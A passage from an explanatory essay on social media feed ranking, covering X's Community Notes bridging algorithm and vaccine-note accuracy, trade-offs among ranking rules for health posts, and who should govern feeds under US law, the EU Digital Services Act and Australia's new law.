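The attack would win a simple vote, but the model uses its viewpoint score to account for the difference between the two sides, leaving only the remainder for its intercept. For the correction, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.8 for a rater on the left and 0.3 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.7 for one on the right, so X shows the correction. X still wouldn't show the attack if another thousand raters from the left were recruited.

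With real data, many combinations of values fit the ratings about equally well. The software chooses the values that minimise

$$\sum_{u,n} (r_{un} - \hat r_{un})^2 + \lambda_i(\mu^2 + i_u^2 + i_n^2) + \lambda_f(f_u^2 + f_n^2)$$

The first part measures how far the predictions are from the actual ratings, and the rest is a penalty on large values, summed over all raters and notes. Because λ<sub>i</sub> is larger than λ<sub>f</sub>, the software attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, and gives a note a high intercept only when viewpoint can't explain its support.

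The penalty also makes the system slow, so the misleading post keeps circulating while the correction gathers ratings. In a simplified version where the penalty has the weight of five ratings, the correction's intercept would be 0.30 after ten ratings and would reach 0.40 only after forty.

### The record on COVID-19 vaccines

A team led by John Ayers of the University of California San Diego examined notes from the system's first year, December 2022 to December 2023. Of 45,783 notes, 657 were about COVID-19 vaccination. The team checked a random sample of 205 with help from an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*.

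Qualcomm Institute's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that 97.5% of the sampled notes were entirely accurate, 2% were partly accurate and 0.5% were inaccurate. About half cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed research, and another 44% cited moderately credible ones such as major news outlets. Half the notes were about supposed side effects, and more than a third were about conspiracy theories.

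This is an excellent record for volunteers, but Nimit Desai, one of the researchers, said the notes typically addressed obvious misinformation. Notes may do less well with the misleading headlines from mainstream outlets that Allen and colleagues found did more damage. Accuracy also doesn't measure how many correct notes failed to win enough support from both sides.

The posts in the sample with viewing data had 201 million views, about a million each, including any views before a note appeared. The team did not report how many people saw the notes. If a post received 80% of its million views before its note appeared, only 200,000 views could have included the correction. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that notes appeared too slowly. In November 2025, X announced a pilot of a new scoring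 method in response to such criticism.

Software could write the notes faster. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) describes a system in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote a note about posts saying that Anthony Fauci, a senior US health official, had "finally" admitted that COVID-19 vaccines can cause heart inflammation. The note pointed out that Fauci had acknowledged the rare risk in 2021, and that the inflammation is more common after infection than after vaccination. This corrected a misleading story about a true medical fact. But faster writing would not shorten the wait for raters from both sides to agree.

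### When approval and accuracy disagree

Bridging is least suited to health questions that have already become partisan. Suppose that people approve of a post saying a vaccine is safe only if they already believe it. Going by KFF's January 2026 poll, a recommender that scored posts by their approval in whichever party approved less would give a measles vaccine post 80% or more, a hepatitis B vaccine post 61% and a COVID-19 vaccine post 28%. It would promote vaccine information where the parties agree and demote it where they disagree. Likewise, in the invented Community Notes example, a note with the COVID-19 approval rates (79% on the left and 28% on the right) would have an intercept of about 0.24 and stay hidden, however good its evidence.

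The vaccine notes that X displayed show that this outcome is not inevitable. Someone who distrusts a vaccine can still accept that a particular video is fake or that a quotation is out of context. But raters don't judge sources purely on quality. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) lists examples of notes that raters marked as having missing or unreliable sources, even though the notes cited professional fact-checkers. One was a note that mRNA vaccines do not cause cancer, with a link to FactCheck.org. Citing an expert source therefore doesn't guarantee approval, though the examples don't show how often raters object to such sources.

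The opposite error is also possible, since both parties' supporters may like a false claim about a vitamin or a miracle diet. Burton and colleagues make a similar point about climate change. Whether the sea will rise by more than 30 centimetres by 2100 is a question of fact, so bringing everyone to the same answer is useful only if that answer is right. They argue that continued disagreement can be better, because averaging people's views may cancel out their errors. Averaging works less well for vaccines if most people on one side err in the same direction.

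Ranking by source reliability avoids this problem, but a platform that promotes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is relying on an agency whose leaders and advice change with the president. Using many medical bodies, including foreign ones, would make the feed depend less on one government. The ranking might still look partisan if those bodies all contradicted one party's leaders.

| Rule for health posts | In favour | Against |
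|---|---|---|
| Ignore predicted replies and reshares | Needs no judgement about truth or party | Leaves popular false claims in place |
| Demote hostility | Reduces party conflict without taking a medical position | Spares polite falsehoods and can bury a doctor's angry but accurate warning |
| Promote reliable sources | Best chance of showing accurate advice | Can look partisan, and repeats experts' mistakes |
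| Promote what both sides approve of | Harder for one party to dismiss as biased | Can bury true claims that one party rejects |
| Add notes approved by both sides | Accurate so far, and leaves the post visible | Slow, and covers few posts |

Ignoring predicted replies and reshares is the easiest of these ranking rules to defend, because it removes an advantage for provocative posts without favouring any medical claim. It should be the starting point for health content, though it won't bring accurate information to people who don't already see it.

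A platform could combine two of the other rules by first selecting posts that meet a medical standard of accuracy, then using approval from both sides to choose among them. If five posts correctly explain a vaccine's risks, the recommender might favour one by a doctor whom people in both parties trust over one that mocks the unvaccinated. Bridging would then affect who delivers the information and how, but not which facts people see.

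No experiment discussed here has tested this combination, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not measure health beliefs. The standard of accuracy could also be wrong, especially early in an outbreak, when experts know least. A platform could limit that risk by applying the standard only to well-established findings, such as the safety record of the measles vaccine. For newer questions, it could ignore predicted replies and reshares when ranking posts, without promoting either side's answer.

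## Who should decide what a feed favours

Somebody has to decide how strongly to demote hostile posts in a feed, which medical bodies to trust and which posts count as political. Even a chronological feed favours people who post often. These decisions could rest with the company that runs the feed, the person who reads it, the government, or a body independent of all three.

### The platform

A company can test a ranking change on millions of people and reverse it within days if it goes wrong, which no legislature can do. Different companies can also try different rules, so one mistake doesn't affect every feed.

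Companies say their recommenders already do good. According to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026), one platform said it recommends less borderline content and more authoritative sources on news and health. Another said its automated systems catch more than 90% of hate speech, self-harm material and graphic violence before any user reports it, but this figure does not show how the company ranks the content it leaves up.

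The main objection to letting companies decide is that they have a financial interest in what the feed favours. Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend Facebook's changes to health ranking if they reduced engagement, and some of the rankers that Stray and colleagues tested did reduce time spent on Facebook. Competition is a weak check because people who leave a platform can't take their friends and followers with them. An owner may also have political interests. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed moved some users' opinions to the right. Their experiment doesn't show that anyone intended this, but users had no say in it.

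### What the US Constitution protects

In 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. Supporters said the companies were censoring conservatives. The Supreme Court considered both laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) and sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered.

The majority still told the lower courts that a platform compiling a feed by its own standards is expressing itself, much as a newspaper editor does by choosing articles, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. A state can't override them just because it wants a better balance of opinions. Three justices thought this part of the opinion was not binding. If lower courts follow this guidance, a law ordering Facebook to promote posts liked by supporters of both parties would probably fail.

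The majority said it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards. Oddly, a company that ranks purely by predicted clicks might therefore have less protection than one that also demotes insults, because the second applies a standard of its own. Real platforms use both behavioural predictions and content standards, so courts will have to look at how each system works.

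Courts have not settled how far states can restrict algorithmic feeds to protect children. Federal judges have struck down some state laws restricting these feeds for young users, according to Change Research (2026). But in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a federal appeals court declined to block most of a similar law in California.

A platform that claims constitutional protection for its feed as speech may be held liable for what it recommends. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court reasoned that if recommendations are a platform's own expression, the company can't rely on the federal law that shields it from liability for what users post.

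### The user

Letting people choose their own ranking avoids giving a company or a minister power over everyone's feed. Polls suggest that many Americans would choose a different ranking from the one platforms give them. The 2026 figures below come from YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, and the age figures from an earlier YouGov poll.

| Group | Prefer chronological | Prefer algorithmic |
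|---|---|---|
| All adults, 2026 | 46% | 26% |
| Heaviest social media users, 2026 | 38% | 44% |
| Adults under 30, earlier poll | 30% | 51% |
| Older adults, earlier poll | 57% | 16% |

Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. But they may be heavy users because they liked it from the start, and many are probably young. People who prefer a chronological feed also don't necessarily object to ranking. In YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, 76% rated chronological display as good for a platform to have, and 48% said the same of algorithmic display.

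Far fewer people may change a setting than say they want to. In Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 experiment on X, about a quarter of participants were using the chronological feed at the start. They were all active users of X, so the figure can't be compared directly with YouGov's 46%, and the share among casual users could be lower. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said people claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm but engage less when they get one. Lower engagement doesn't prove that their stated preference was false, and Hutchinson points out that scrolling less might be good for them.

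Australia is about to provide better evidence. The government's proposal, Albanese and Wells's *My feed, My Way*, would require platforms to notify new and existing users and ask whether they want personalised recommendations in their default feed. Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026, and the government says it will take effect after 12 months, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026).

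Campaigners had asked for recommendations to be off unless a user turned them on. The government chose a pop-up box instead, Rintoul reported in *Social media laws*. The difference matters for people who close the box without reading it. Suppose 46 of every 100 users want a chronological feed, but only one in ten of those 46 would look for the setting. Under the old system, about five would get the feed they want. All 46 would get it if everyone answered the pop-up, but only about 23 would if half of users dismissed it and stayed on the ranked feed.

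Even with a better pop-up, user choice wouldn't stop politicians from writing for everyone else's ranked feed, and some people would choose a ranking that makes their own side look good.

### Rankers from other companies

A choice between two feeds is narrow. A newspaper, a medical association or a start-up could offer its own ranking inside Facebook or X, an idea often called middleware. Bluesky already allows this, which let Brady, Doyle and colleagues test three feeds there.

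An outside ranker on a commercial platform would need access before the platform chooses which posts to show. If it received only the 35 or so posts that X had selected, it could put a clinic's notice above a politician's attack, but it couldn't bring back a notice that X had already dropped. The ranker would therefore need the candidate posts and either X's predictions or enough of the user's history to make its own.

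That history is sensitive, and so are posts shared privately by friends, who may not have agreed to let a ranking company see them. The company's software would also have to work on phones and respond within about a second, and the company would have to pay for the computing. If it did so by selling advertisements, it would have the same reason as the platform to keep people scrolling.

### The state

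Governments can impose one rule on every platform, whereas a company that cleans up its feed alone may lose users' time to competitors, as happened in Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' browser experiment. Elected governments can also compel companies to disclose how ranking works.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most developed attempt to regulate feeds. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and enforces those rules. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list in August 2026.

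The act has three duties that bear directly on ranking:

- Under Articles 34 and 35, the largest platforms must assess each year how their services, including their recommenders, could harm civic discourse, elections or public health, among other things. They must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce those risks.
- Under Article 27, online platforms must explain in plain language which criteria matter most in their recommendations, and why.
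- Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that is not based on profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

Under the last duty, a platform can still make the profiled feed the default, and the version without profiling need not be chronological. A list of the most popular videos in a country would satisfy the rule. In Germano and colleagues' model, a list with no personalisation still favoured extreme articles if it gave sharing a high weight. In 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice of an unprofiled feed, after finding that its apps switched them back.

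The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks is broad but vague. The act doesn't define healthy civic discourse or set a limit on hostility. Companies first assess their own risks, and outside auditors then check their compliance. The resulting reports are public, but Scott and Jahangir (2026) call them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand" in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

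### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission has started to challenge recommenders, but not yet over politics. On 6 November 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed leads people into "rabbit holes" of videos on subjects such as sadness and body image. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that EU officials called this their first direct challenge to a major social media platform's engagement-based recommendations.

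The European Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users explicitly say they want (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok called the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate". It can respond before a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue.

If the Commission succeeds, the change could also affect political videos, because the same formula ranks them. Ignoring viewing time would remove one reason the formula promotes hostile posts that people look at without liking. Giving more weight to what users say they want might have less effect, because people in Milli and colleagues' audit objected mostly to attacks on their own side.

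The case against X comes closer to political ranking. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation into how X manages the risks of its recommenders, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*. The officials described the TikTok case as a first, which implies that they had made no finding against X's ranking by November. X's €120 million fine in December 2025 was for other breaches, including obstructing researchers.

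The Commission has also fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million, partly for poorly assessing how its recommender spreads illegal products, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*. Illegal goods are easier to identify than damage to civic discourse. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks what regulators can achieve on contested content if they can't enforce the law over sexual images of children that X's chatbot Grok generated. The Grok case is a fair test of the Commission's willingness to act, but success there wouldn't show that it can judge political ranking fairly.

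The objection to state control is that a government may use it against critics. Australia's new law also requires platforms to reduce foreseeable harm, with penalties of up to 5% of global revenue. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "a blank check for political censorship", and that the US ambassador warned that vague definitions would push companies to remove lawful speech. This concern is much stronger against broad duties to prevent harm than against the choice of feed, which leaves the decision to users. White House pressure on Facebook over vaccine posts showed that officials may press platforms for changes even without such a law.

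### Independent and public bodies

A body with its own funding and fixed terms of office could decide what a feed favours without shareholders or ministers controlling the decision. It might include doctors, mediators and randomly chosen citizens, and publish its reasons.

Someone still has to appoint its members. In the earlier YouGov poll, only 4% preferred a feed chosen by an editorial team or an appointed user. Existing bodies also have limited powers. Meta's Oversight Board can overturn decisions on individual posts, but its advice on wider policy isn't binding.

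An independent body would be easier to defend if it measured results instead of choosing posts. It could set a standard survey of hostility between parties, require platforms to report how each major ranking change affects the answers, and check those reports. Companies would still control the ranking formula, but they would no longer be the only ones who know its effects. The body would still be making a political judgement by choosing to measure hostility.

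### Is reducing hostility a legitimate aim?

Anger is sometimes justified. People who campaign against segregation, corruption or a dangerous medicine usually have to accuse someone, and their opponents often call them divisive. A feed that promotes calm posts could favour people who are content with things as they are. It could also make voters feel warmer towards a party that deserves their distrust.

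Defenders of such ranking reply that they want to change how people disagree, not how much. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe distinguishes adversaries, who fight for opposing aims but accept each other's right to do so, from enemies, who want to destroy each other. On this view, a recommender should leave alone a fierce attack on a policy but demote a post that treats the other party's voters as less than human.

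The distinction is sound, but software doesn't reliably apply it. One of the rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge penalised moral outrage and fearmongering, categories that could include an accurate warning about a real danger. A narrower rule, limited to threats, dehumanising language and support for political violence, would demote fewer legitimate complaints but would probably reduce hostility less.

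Leaving engagement-based ranking in place isn't neutral either, since it can amplify hostility, as it did on Twitter. A company that stops amplifying hostility interferes less with dissent than one that ranks angry posts lower than a chronological feed would. Ending the amplification is much easier to justify, especially as Stray and colleagues' rankers had no detectable effect on support for political violence.

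The greater danger is that someone uses the same software for one side. Suppose a platform subtracts a penalty for hostility:

$$\text{score}(i) = E(i) - \beta_{s}\,H(i)$$

*E* is the post's engagement score, *H* its hostility and β<sub>s</sub> the penalty for posts from side *s*. Two posts from opposing sides might each have an engagement score of 0.5 and a hostility of 0.6. If the penalty is 0.5 for both sides, each post scores 0.2. If an owner or a government quietly sets the penalty to zero for its own supporters, their post scores 0.5 and the opponents' post still scores 0.2.

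Users might not notice a change in what their feed favours. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X shifted feelings in both directions, yet 74% of participants reported no impact on their experience, according to *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?* (Becker, 2025).

An auditor could look for bias by swapping the party names in real posts and checking whether the scores change. This would catch a different penalty for each side, or a classifier that is harsher on one of them. An even-handed rule will still demote more posts from one party's supporters if they post more threats, and they will probably call it biased. Publishing the rule and the test results would at least let others judge the complaint.

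### What researchers need, and what they can get

Outsiders can't run such checks with public posts alone. The data they need depends on the question:

| Question | What researchers need | What they can use without the platform's help |
|---|---|---|
| Does ranking amplify hostility? | The posts each user saw, and the candidates that the recommender passed over | Browser extensions, which record what people see but not the full list of candidates |
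| Does the feed change attitudes? | Random assignment to different rankings, and surveys | Browser extensions or paid volunteers |
| Do politicians adapt to ranking? | Years of posts with their reach, and the dates of ranking changes | Public posts and whatever changes the company announces |
| What happens when everyone's feed changes? | Different rankings in randomly chosen regions | Nothing comparable |

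Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. Those who meet certain conditions can request data that is already public, such as posts and their reaction counts. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data, which could include what users were shown. The research must concern risks within the EU, so Article 40 is little help in measuring hostility between American parties, and the United States has no comparable law.

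The right has been hard to use. X's procedures were "fraught with obstacles" and undermined research into several risks, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals to remedy the breaches behind its fine, Satellifacts reported in *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). The Commission had also preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok used burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the social scientist Katrin Weller described Article 40 as helpful but imperfect at a conference in September 2026.

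Article 40 requires platforms to share data but not to run experiments, so even full access would not let researchers change anyone's feed. The TikTok case offers one opportunity for an experiment. If the company agrees to stop ranking by viewing time, the Commission could ask it to introduce the change across European regions in a random order and give approved researchers the results.
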